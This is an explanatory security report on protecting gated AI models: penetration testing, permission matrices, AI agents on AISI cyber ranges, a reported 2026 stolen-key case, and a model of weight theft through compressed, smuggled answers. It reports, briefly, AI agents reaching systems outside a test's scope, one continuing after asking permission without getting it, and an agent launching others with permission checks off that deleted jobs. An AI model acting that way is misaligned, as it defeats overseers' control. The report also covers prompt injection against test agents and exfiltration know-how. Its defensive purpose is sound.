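| Informed | Diagrams, source code, settings and an account for each role | Authorisation errors, unsafe code and wrong settings throughout the stack | How long an outsider would take to discover the same things |
| Assumed-breach | A foothold, such as an employee's account | How far an intruder could get and which inner defences would stop them | How the intruder would get in |

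Black-box tests are attractive because they resemble a real attack. But as Scarfone and colleagues point out, attackers can take as long as they need, while testers work to a deadline. If the testers in the example spend three weeks mapping the network and the gateway then holds, they will have almost nothing to report about the defences behind it. An attacker who gets through in the fifth month will face untested defences. Giving the testers a network diagram partly makes up for their limited time.

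A company with a gated model should expect patient attackers, so it will usually learn more from an informed or assumed-breach test than from a black-box test. If it wants all three, the black-box test should come first, before the testers learn things an outsider would not know. In the example, the company might spend one week on the black-box test, two on the informed test and the last on the assumed-breach test.

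The company decides separately whether to warn its own staff. In a covert test, senior managers know about the attack but the IT staff do not, so the test shows how well the staff detect and respond to intruders. A covert test is slower and more expensive, because the testers have to avoid attention, and it finds fewer flaws. Scarfone and colleagues mention that some organisations appoint a trusted third party who can check whether an alarm comes from the test before the staff respond to it as a real attack.

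### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement authorise the testers to do things the company normally forbids, and set limits on them. For a gated model, they might include the following:

- The testers may not copy any part of the weights or change a live filter.
- They use only harmless prompts, even on a path that has no filters.
- They attack from a fixed set of addresses, so that administrators can distinguish the test from a real intrusion.
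- They stop and phone a named person if a system becomes unstable, or if they find signs of a real intruder.
- They encrypt their notes, and delete them and any leftover tools by an agreed date.

Deleting the notes matters because they would greatly help a thief reach the gated model's weights. Scarfone and colleagues recommend also recording in the plan who can allow testing to restart after an incident. They advise organisations to involve lawyers in any intrusive test.

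The company may prefer that testers attack a copy of the service, where a crash would not affect customers. Scarfone and colleagues suggest this for techniques likely to cause an outage, but warn that copies usually differ from the real system in ways that hide flaws. A copy built for a test is also unlikely to include forgotten accounts and old servers. For a gated model, the safest compromise is often for testers to try to gain access to the real servers and use the copy for anything that might cause a crash.

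### Reconnaissance and attempted entry

The testers begin by listing everything that seems to belong to the service. They read public domain name records, developer documentation, and job adverts that mention particular software. They also look for old versions of the interface and copies hosted by partners. Before attacking an address, they confirm who owns it, even if the client supplied it, because a typo could lead them to attack someone else's network.

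They then compare their list with the company's own inventory. A server that the company didn't know it had is a finding in itself.

Next, the testers try the possible ways in. A scan can reveal possible flaws, but only trying to exploit them shows whether they work on this system. The testers check whether the gateway accepts expired credentials, whether an old version of the interface lacks a check that the current one has, and whether a management interface can be reached from outside. If the rules allow it, they may also phone the support desk posing as a customer who has lost access, since a helpful employee could let them bypass the whole vetting process.

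### Testing who may do what

During the informed part of the test, the testers check permissions one at a time. Suppose that the company has five user roles and four versions of the model: a public one, a gated one with relaxed filters, a pre-release one, and an unfiltered one for its own safety researchers. It controls six operations: sending a query, reading the logs, reading the filter settings, changing them, loading a version onto a server, and copying the weights. This gives

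5 roles × 4 versions × 6 operations = 120 combinations

The company has to say which of these should succeed. The table lists them, and the system should refuse everything else.

| Role | Public | Gated | Pre-release | Unfiltered | Allowed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public customer | Query | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 1 |
| Approved customer | Query | Query | Nothing | Nothing | 2 |
| Contractor who tests filters | Query | Query | Query | Nothing | 3 |
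| Safety researcher | Query, read logs | Query, read logs | Query, read logs | Query, read logs | 8 |
| Operations engineer | Read filter settings, load | Read filter settings, load | Read filter settings, load | Read filter settings, load | 8 |

The system should therefore allow 22 combinations and refuse 98. No role lets a person acting alone change filter settings or copy weights, because the company has a separate two-person procedure for each.

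Writing this table is often useful before anyone runs a test. The company might discover that nobody ever decided whether contractors should see the pre-release version.

For every combination, the testers log in with that role, attempt the operation and compare the result with the table. The security firm AppSec Labs records in each test case what it proves, how to carry it out, what must be in place beforehand and what a positive result looks like. Most of the 120 tests can follow one template, and a short program can run them in minutes. Attempts to copy weights should use a harmless substitute file with the same permissions, and attempts to change or load anything should use dummy settings and versions.

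NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026) argues that fixed test cases suit software that always responds in the same way, but fail for AI. This is a good objection to using them to judge a model's answers, which vary from one attempt to the next. Permissions can still be tested this way because ordinary software enforces them and the correct response to each combination is always the same.

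Testers have to distinguish a refusal by the server from a refusal by the model. If the server passes on a request it should have blocked and the model then declines to help, the tester sees a refusal even though the access check failed. Testers can avoid this confusion by asking the model to add two small numbers, a harmless task that it should not refuse. If they get the sum, the server let the request through.

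Suppose 119 of the 120 results match the table. The exception is the contractor, who asks the unfiltered version for a sum and gets the right answer. A percentage is the wrong way to report this test, because a single mismatch is enough to give an intruder unfiltered access, even when the score is over 99%.

### Moving around inside

In the last week, the testers start with a foothold, such as a customer support employee's account. They find out what the account can reach, look for ways to gain more privileges, and repeat the process from each new position. Scarfone and colleagues note that most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw could.

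The support account might be able to read a troubleshooting page that shows the internal address of a management interface. That interface might accept any request from inside the network because its designers assumed the firewall would block outsiders. Together, these weaknesses would let anyone who took over the account send queries that bypass the filters.

Many of the weaknesses testers exploit are unsafe settings. Scarfone and colleagues list misconfigurations first among common types of weakness and say they are usually easy to exploit. They also recommend testing worst cases, such as an administrator who attacks the company's own systems. This test is important for a gated model because administrators may have legitimate access to the machines that hold the weights.

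### Proof without touching the weights

The testers may be able to open the folder that holds the weights. Copying the weights would prove this, but it would also put a second copy outside the company's defences, which is the loss the test was supposed to prevent.

A marker file avoids this. Before the test, someone at the company creates a small file containing a long random code, stores it beside the weights and keeps a record of the code. If the testers can quote the code, they have shown that they could read that folder. They have practically no chance of guessing a code of 128 random bits. AISI uses a similar idea to evaluate the hacking skills of AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes challenges in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag".

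The marker must have the same permissions and encryption key as the weights. If its permissions are looser, the testers may be able to read it when they couldn't have read the weights, and the company will get a false alarm. If they are stricter, the testers may miss a real problem.

| What the testers want to show | Harmless proof | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| They can read the weights | Quote the code in the marker file | Whether a file as large as the weights could leave the network |
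| They can change filter settings | Change a dummy setting that no filter uses | Whether anyone would notice a change to a real filter |
| Their requests bypass the filters | Send a meaningless phrase that the company has added to the filters' block list | Whether the model itself would refuse a dangerous request |
| They control a server that runs the model | Read a second marker that only the server's administrator can open | Whether extra protections, such as confidential computing, would still hide the weights in memory |

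A marker can also be useful after the test. Anyone who copies the whole folder also copies the marker, so the company can search its backups, test servers and employees' laptops for the marker's code. If the code turns up somewhere unexpected, a copy of the weights is probably there too.

The testers should stop once they have the proof. Scarfone and colleagues say that a test can end when the next action would cause damage and still show that the damage was possible.

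### From a wrong answer to a repair

The testers should phone the company about the contractor's account the same day rather than wait for the final report. The report then records the role, version and operation, the expected and actual results, the time of the request, and the reply, so that someone else can check the finding.

The finding also needs a severity rating. The usual 0-to-10 score, from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), is misleading here because it doesn't account for what the model behind the interface can do. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 6.5, or medium, if anyone with a basic account can easily exploit it over the network and it exposes confidential information without altering or disabling anything. For guardrail failures, YesWeHack has moved away from CVSS and asks how harmful the behaviour would be in its setting, how reliably someone could repeat it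 and who might be affected. By those criteria, a contractor's login that gives reliable access to an unfiltered hacking model is critical.

The company should first block contractors from the unfiltered version, preferably within hours. It should then search the logs for similar earlier requests, because a contractor or an intruder may have found the mistake before the testers did.

Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to look for the root cause of a finding, which may be a faulty procedure. Suppose the company's software checks only whether a user belongs to the "internal" group, and an administrator put the contractors in that group so that they could see the pre-release version. Removing this one contractor would not stop the next one from getting the same access. A better repair is to have the inference server check the role, version and operation for every request and refuse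 any that isn't on the list of permitted combinations. RAND links the role-based controls it recommends for model weights to the OWASP risk called "broken function level authorization", in which an interface lets users perform operations reserved for others.

In the retest, the testers should run all 120 combinations again, because a change to the permissions may have broken something that used to work. They should also try the same request through old versions of the interface and partner-hosted copies. If the company serves the model through two routes and in three regions, the 120 combinations become 720, which a program can still run before every release.

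Frequent retesting is worthwhile because small changes can open new gaps. SecureLayer7's *AI Pentesting* says that changes to things such as system prompts, connected tools and application settings can introduce a new risk, even if they seem unrelated to security.

The final report should also list the attacks that failed and anything the testers did not test. Otherwise, the company might assume that everything outside the findings is secure.

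### AI agents as testers

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, reading the results of each action before choosing and carrying out the next. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev and Nath, 2026) surveys many agents built for security testing. A person checks the actions that PentestGPT proposes, while other agents, such as HackSynth, are fully autonomous.

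The best public evidence of what such agents can do comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The first range, The Last Ones, is a small and weakly defended network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the agent must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems.

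AISI built the third range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains and endpoint protection on its machines. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research domain. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that, unlike the first range, Zero Energy had no planted route for the agents to find.

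| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

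The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The results for the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The rise from three to six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, which the April version could not. A failed run can still complete many of the steps, and the April version averaged 22 of the 32 on The Last Ones. The difference on Zero Energy is much too large to be chance, although a model with an 80% success rate would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding in 12 runs out of 12.

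These attacks were on simulated networks, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. Some of Windows' defences were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", so the result is evidence about a network's inner defences rather than about breaking in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

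However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. The NCSC also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

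Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in the firm's own simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a model that does well on one set of networks may fail completely on a better-defended one. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened too, but the two organisations presumably mean different things by the word.

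### The cost of testing and of attack

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At the median price, twelve runs of the newer model would cost about $2,000.

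In 2008, Scarfone and colleagues thought that an annual penetration test might be enough, given its high cost and the risk of damage. Agents have sharply reduced one part of the cost. A provider could now afford to have them attack a copy of its serving stack after every major change, and keep human testers for an annual test and for problems that need judgement. Attacking the live service still risks damage, such as a crashed server, even when the test is cheap.

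The saving will probably be proportionally larger for attackers, because they don't need anyone's consent and have no duty to report or repair anything. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test costs $60,000, of which $35,000 pays for the hands-on work and the rest for planning, supervision and the report. If agents reduce the cost of the hands-on work to $2,000, the whole test becomes 55% cheaper. An attacker with the same hands-on costs and no others would save 94%.

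Low prices also let an attacker try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 30% success rate of the April Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, five attempts would give an 83% chance. However, the formula assumes that nobody notices the failures. If defenders catch a share d of the failed attempts and then shut the attacker out for good, the overall chance can't exceed

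p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 30% and d at 50%, the limit is 46%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Monitoring therefore becomes more valuable as attempts get cheaper. The agents' ability to avoid detection may also be improving more slowly than their other skills. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

Attackers may not be able to get an agent this capable, because the publicly served models have the safeguards that AISI switched off. An intruder with unfiltered access to a gated model would have such an agent, which is another reason to protect these models. The NCSC expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027. It advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

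An agent that reaches its goal has also done only part of a tester's job, because an attacker needs just one route but the company wants to know about all of them. The company can find more by closing the first route the agents find and running them again until they stop succeeding, with people checking each finding. The agents may still miss whole classes of problem, particularly those that depend on a contract or on the company's intentions. In the authorisation example, an agent can test all 120 combinations, but only the company can specify the correct result for each.

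### Keeping test agents within scope

In 2026, AI agents in security tests at more than one company reached real systems outside the tests. Human testers will usually stop when they are unsure whether a machine belongs to the client, but a company can't rely on instructions alone to make an agent do the same. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in simulated tests the model sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

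The network should therefore enforce the scope. A separate firewall that the agent can't change should let the agent's machine connect only to addresses on the approved list. If the agent needs a model hosted by another company, the firewall can allow that one connection. The agent's credentials should work only on the systems under test and expire when the test ends. If an action needs human approval, the software should hold it until a person approves it.

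An agent can also receive misleading instructions from the systems it attacks. Dev and Nath point out that the agent reads text the target controls and turns its conclusions directly into commands, so someone who plants text on a server could redirect the agent towards the wrong machine. A firewall would still limit where those commands could go. A person should also be able to stop the agent immediately, from a machine that the agent can't reach.

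Someone should try to break the isolation before the agent starts. Experts designed Zero Energy but misconfigured a router, which the agents used to reach internal services. AISI had switched off the internet connection, so the mistake gave the agents an early advantage but did not let them escape.

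## Entry with valid credentials: stolen keys and the Mythos Preview case

An intruder with a valid key doesn't need any of the flaws that scanners and penetration testers look for. Patches and firewalls make no difference, because the gateway receives a well-formed request with a genuine credential and lets it through.

Most API keys are bearer credentials, meaning the system accepts them from anyone who presents them. The provider does not repeat its sign-up checks with every request.

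### The trade in stolen keys

Keys are easy to leak, for instance when a developer publishes code that contains one. A thief can use the key or sell it.

Microsoft sued such a group in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and made the lawsuit public the next month. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' exposed credentials from public websites, used them to get into the company's AI services, and resold the access with instructions for making content that the services were supposed to block. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said that some people wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the buyers made the images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

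Buyers of a stolen key get a service that someone else pays for and, if the model is gated, access that they could not buy legally. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes attacks in which someone used a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data or staff. Anthropic caught several of these only by comparing many requests over time, which is one of its reasons for the 30-day retention period.

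### What the press reported in April 2026

The best-known case of this kind involves Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported it first, and other outlets repeated its account. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, members of a private Discord channel gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, using the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the contractor's employer evaluates Anthropic's models.

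The group still had to find the model, and guessed its online location from the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They knew those formats from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had allegedly taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that had been compromised.

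The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) says the group avoided cybersecurity work to reduce the risk of detection. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg received screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that someone had access, but they can't confirm how the group got in or everything it did there.

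Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone further.

### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes a very similar breach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the fullest summary. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate answers for training, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and then used models outside their assigned work. Access remained possible for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it included Mythos Preview.

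Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day. According to ai.rud.is, the flaw was in a data collection platform, and the access ran through the vendor environment, not the production API that customers use.

| | Bloomberg's unnamed source | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | Members of a Discord channel, one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
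| How | The contractor's credentials and a guess at the model's location | A flaw in a data collection platform, which gave them an API key |
| When | From 7 April | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview |
| Other models | Other unreleased Anthropic models | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |
| What they did | Built simple websites, avoided cybersecurity work | Used models without permission |
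| What they didn't reach | Not stated | Weights, customer data, Anthropic's core networks |

The risk report and Bloomberg's story probably describe the same incident, though coverage of the report doesn't connect them. Both involve the same model, contractors and a vendor's environment in the same month. The dates also fit, since 15 days passed between the announcement on 7 April and SiliconANGLE's report of Anthropic's statement on 22 April. The outside tip may have been a journalist's question.

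The accounts differ mainly on how the group got in. Both could be true if a contractor logged in to the platform with their own credentials, used the flaw there to get a more powerful key, and then guessed the name of the model to request, though this is conjecture. The alternative is that two separate groups of contractors reached the same restricted model within the same few weeks, which would reflect worse on Anthropic.

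Anthropic has confirmed that contractors obtained a key and used Mythos Preview without permission. The details about the Discord channel, the guessed location and the harmless websites come only from Bloomberg's unnamed source. Anthropic itself found that no one took the weights, and nothing in the press reports contradicts this.

### Platforms without filters

While the contractors had access to Mythos Preview, it was running without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. This probably had the same cause as a much larger failure, which The Next Web reports happened on the same platforms.

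From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It also stopped the system from recording which requests the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer.

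Anthropic had left the vetting of these people to outside vendors. It thinks that someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job at one of those vendors, for instance testing models for dangerous answers.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the human side of the conversations from this period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either good or bad purposes.

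This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the platforms for a long weapons project. Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were too short to help much. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of the whole document, disputes that argument. Someone stuck on one problem might need only one good answer. A review after the fact also depends on a model detecting such an answer among millions of ordinary ones.

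Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that similar faults exist. It has also revised its February estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms.

### Which guardrails remained

The contractors sent queries with a credential that wasn't theirs to use, on a path where some of the outer guardrails were off. This combined two kinds of access, both short of full access, which would have required holding the weights.

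| Guardrail | State during the incident | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of users | Bypassed | Anthropic's account |
| Refusals trained into the model | In place | Inferred, since nobody could alter the weights |
| Biological filters | Not blocking | Anthropic's account |
| Filters for hacking requests | Unknown | The published accounts mention only biological filters |
| Records of conversations | Kept | Anthropic reviewed the logs afterwards |
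| Power to end the access | In place | Anthropic ended it within 90 minutes |

The fourth row is the most important gap in the public record because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly for its hacking ability. thezvi describes the conversations as unrestricted, which, if literally true, means that only the model's trained refusals limited what the contractors could do with it. The incident was much less serious if the hacking filters were on.

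thezvi's main worry is that someone used the key for distillation. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the copy measurably better at high-risk tasks. Reaching 10,000 in two weeks would take about 714 a day, or one every two minutes. A simple program could easily do that, but it would be obvious in the logs, and the accounts of Anthropic's review don't mention it.

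### What four kinds of test could have found

The published accounts don't describe the flaw in detail, so the analysis below covers how four common tests would probably have performed. The incident combined a flaw that exposed a key, a key that reached too many models, and a path without filters. If Bloomberg's source is right, a contractor also shared access with people who had no access of their own.

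| Test | Flaw that exposed the key | Key that reached too much | Missing filters | Shared login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scan | Only if the flaw was already public | No | No | No |
| Authorisation test | No | Yes, if it covered the platform's keys | Only with a test phrase | No |
| Review of key permissions | No | Yes | Yes, if it listed exemptions from filters | No |
| Test of the contractor's environment | Probably | Yes, once the testers had the key | Only with a test phrase | Only whether anyone noticed |

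An outside scan would have been nearly useless. The platform and the model both required a credential, and a platform built for one company's feedback work is unlikely to be in a scanner's catalogue. Scanners that search public code for leaked keys would have helped against the group that Microsoft sued, but not here, because the contractors got the key from inside the platform.

The authorisation test described earlier, which tries each role against each model, would have done better. Its table would have listed data labellers as having no access to Mythos Preview, so an answer from the model would have exposed the problem. But the testers could easily have missed it by trying only a labeller's own account, which may have been correctly blocked while the platform held a more powerful key for its own use. The table therefore needs a row for each software key as well as each kind of person.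 A test limited to the production API would have found nothing, because the contractors never used it.

A review of key permissions takes the least work of the four tests because it doesn't require an attack. An engineer lists every key, its owner, the models it can call, any filters it skips and the date it expires. An internal-use flag on the traffic of 50,000 outsiders should have stood out. The review would have shown how much damage a stolen key could do, though not that a labeller could steal one.

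Periodic reviews can miss short-lived problems. Mythos Preview was on the path for about two weeks, so a quarterly review would have had about a 15% chance of falling within that period. The filters were missing for eleven months, long enough for at least three quarterly reviews. An automatic check whenever someone adds a model would be better, because a key with permission to use "all models" gets access to a restricted model on the day it arrives, without anyone deciding that it should.

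Only a test of the contractor's environment would have had a good chance of finding the flaw itself. The testers would start with an ordinary labeller's account and try to reach anything beyond the assigned task. The contractors did the same, and they were probably not professional intruders. Even this test could miss the flaw if it was on another vendor's platform or if someone introduced it a week after the test.

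None of the four would have stopped a contractor from handing a login to friends. A tester can simulate this only by using a volunteer's credentials from an unfamiliar computer and timing the response.

### Narrow and short-lived keys

A provider can limit in advance what a thief can do with a stolen key. Each key should work only for a listed set of models. A platform for rating answers from one model, for example, needs a key for that model alone. The platform should also keep the key on its server and never send it to workers' browsers. The server can then check each worker's task before passing a request on.

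The damage also depends on how long a key lasts. The number of requests a thief can send with one stolen key is at most

requests per minute × minutes until the key expires

At 60 requests a minute, a thief could make about 7.8 million requests with a key that lasts 90 days, but only 3,600 with a token that expires after an hour. The lower figure assumes that the thief can't get another token. A contractor with a working login, or someone who can use the same flaw again, can get a new one every hour. Short lifetimes therefore work best against keys that have leaked from code or logs, and less well against insiders.

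A provider can also tie a token to one machine, which signs each request with a second secret stored in a chip it can't be copied from. Someone who copies the token elsewhere can't produce the signature. To protect its weights, Anthropic already requires staff with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations, according to ai.rud.is. Similar rules should apply to vendors' keys that open a restricted model. A determined contractor could still relay friends' questions through an approved computer, but all the requests would then come from that contractor's machine.

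Hiding the model's address adds very little security. A less predictable name would have slowed the Discord group down, but many people have to know the address, and it appears in code, logs and documentation, so the server should be safe even if everyone knows it.

### Filters on every path

Filters limit the harm from a leaked key only if they run on the path the thief uses. The safest place for them is directly in front of the inference server, so that all requests from customers, contractors and employees pass through them.

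Some people need to work without filters. Most of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the model. The mistake was to extend the exemption to everyone else on the platform. An exemption should name the people it covers, state a reason and expire automatically. Turning off blocking should never turn off logging, because logs matter most when there is no other safeguard.

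A provider can check all this with a program that sends a test phrase down every path once an hour. The phrase is the meaningless one that testers use to find out whether a path has filters. If a path returns a normal answer, engineers can learn the same day that a filter is missing, whereas on the feedback platforms it took eleven months. However, the program needs a complete list of paths, and it won't check a path that everyone has forgotten to list.

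ai.rud.is describes another case in which an exemption caused trouble. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was exempt from the company's logging and automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. The company found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

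### Noticing a misused key

Anthropic responded quickly in April, but almost all of the exposure came before the company knew about it. Its 90-minute response was less than half of one percent of the two weeks, so noticing sooner could have reduced the exposure far more than responding faster.

General monitoring for odd behaviour can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a program checks 50,000 contractor accounts every day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. It would raise 50 false alarms a day, or 700 over two weeks. If five contractors were misusing a key and the program caught four, only four of its 704 alarms would be real. The group that Bloomberg described was also trying to look ordinary, which would make it harder to detect.

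Simple rules about permissions produce fewer false alarms. A request made with a labelling key for a model outside its project is suspicious regardless of the prompt's content, and so is sudden use of the key from a network the vendor doesn't use. An outside tip ended the April incident, so a provider should make it easy to report a leaked key and have someone available at all hours to cancel it.

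### Contractors within the test's scope

Both platform failures in the risk report happened in a part of the business that Anthropic's earlier risk assessment had left out. A penetration test can repeat that mistake if it covers the provider's own network but stops at the vendor's login page. The vendor contract should allow testing from the start.

Anthropic has since tightened its rules for outside organisations that evaluate pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. It published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after incidents in which its models, running without cyber safeguards during evaluations, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, these organisations must now use hardened test environments with no internet access by default, check the isolation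 before every evaluation, and monitor the model continuously.

These rules mostly control what a model can reach from the evaluator's environment, whereas the April case was about who could reach the model. The environment needs testing for both. For the second test, testers use a junior contractor's account and try to get an answer from a model that the contractor has no reason to use. If a vendor won't allow this test, the provider can still work with the vendor but should give it only models that are already public.

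## From a compromised server to stolen weights

The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission could send it prompts but never held its weights. An intruder who takes over the server that runs a model is much closer to full access, because the server's memory holds the weights. The intruder still has to copy these large files off the server, and setting off an alarm halfway through leaves them with only part of a model, which is worth far less than a whole one.

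A model's size alone does not prevent the theft of its weights. The weights of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters take up 3.6 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter, and an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer them in 48 minutes. The provider has to limit outbound bandwidth so that the transfer takes long enough for someone to notice it.

### Egress limits and two-person approval

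An egress limit caps how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are far larger than the answers sent to customers, so a machine that starts sending much more data than usual is easy to notice, and the security system can block it. Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and called them the most unusual of more than 100 security controls. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very hard to take the weights out unnoticed.

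According to the full report that Anthropic published with the announcement, preparing to set a limit also helped the company detect intruders, because it first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

The same report describes two-person approval, in which an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Taking over one employee's account is therefore not enough to get the files. But an inference server already has the weights loaded, so an intruder who controls it doesn't need anyone's approval, and the egress limit matters more in that case.

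Anthropic has tightened both controls since:

- In February 2026, Anthropic still listed the two controls and said that the limits made the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It had also set its cloud storage to reject attempts to save weights outside its own protected area.
- By the end of August, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It had also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights.
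- In October, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* described prototypes of air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. The company built them mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and did not concentrate on the physical security they would need. It plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

Blocking outbound traffic by default is stricter than capping it, since data can go only to approved destinations. However, a server that answers customers needs at least one outbound connection. Anthropic's descriptions of the limits don't include a figure for how much data may leave, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing the weights would take.

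The February account also says the protections are not designed to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. These attackers are the most likely to succeed at a theft that takes months.

### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled a patient attacker of this kind. The attacker already controls an inference server and can read the weights, but can't carry a disk out of the building. The provider inspects outgoing traffic and allows only what looks like ordinary answers. The attacker therefore has to smuggle the weights out inside answers sent to accounts they control. The number of days this takes is

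T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the weights
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression
- E is the amount of data the service sends to each account per day
- N is the number of accounts the attacker controls
- s is the share of each answer that can carry stolen data

Brown and colleagues call c a reduction in size, but they multiply by it and set it to 1/32 in their main example, so c is 1/16 for 16-fold compression. Anyone who enters 16 instead will wrongly conclude that compression slows the theft.

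If p is the chance that the provider detects the attacker on any one day, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − p)^T

Suppose the weights fill 2 TB and the attacker controls 10,000 accounts. If each account receives 0.5 megabytes (MB) of answers a day, and a tenth of that can carry stolen data, the attacker can extract 500 MB a day.

| Compression | Days needed | Unnoticed if p = 0.1% | Unnoticed if p = 1% | Unnoticed if p = 5% |
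|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 2% | Practically never | Practically never |
| 16-fold | 250 | 78% | 8% | Practically never |
| 100-fold | 40 | 96% | 67% | 13% |

Compressing the weights 100-fold would cut the time needed to steal them from eleven years, by which point the model would be long obsolete, to less than six weeks. At a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief would usually finish undetected.

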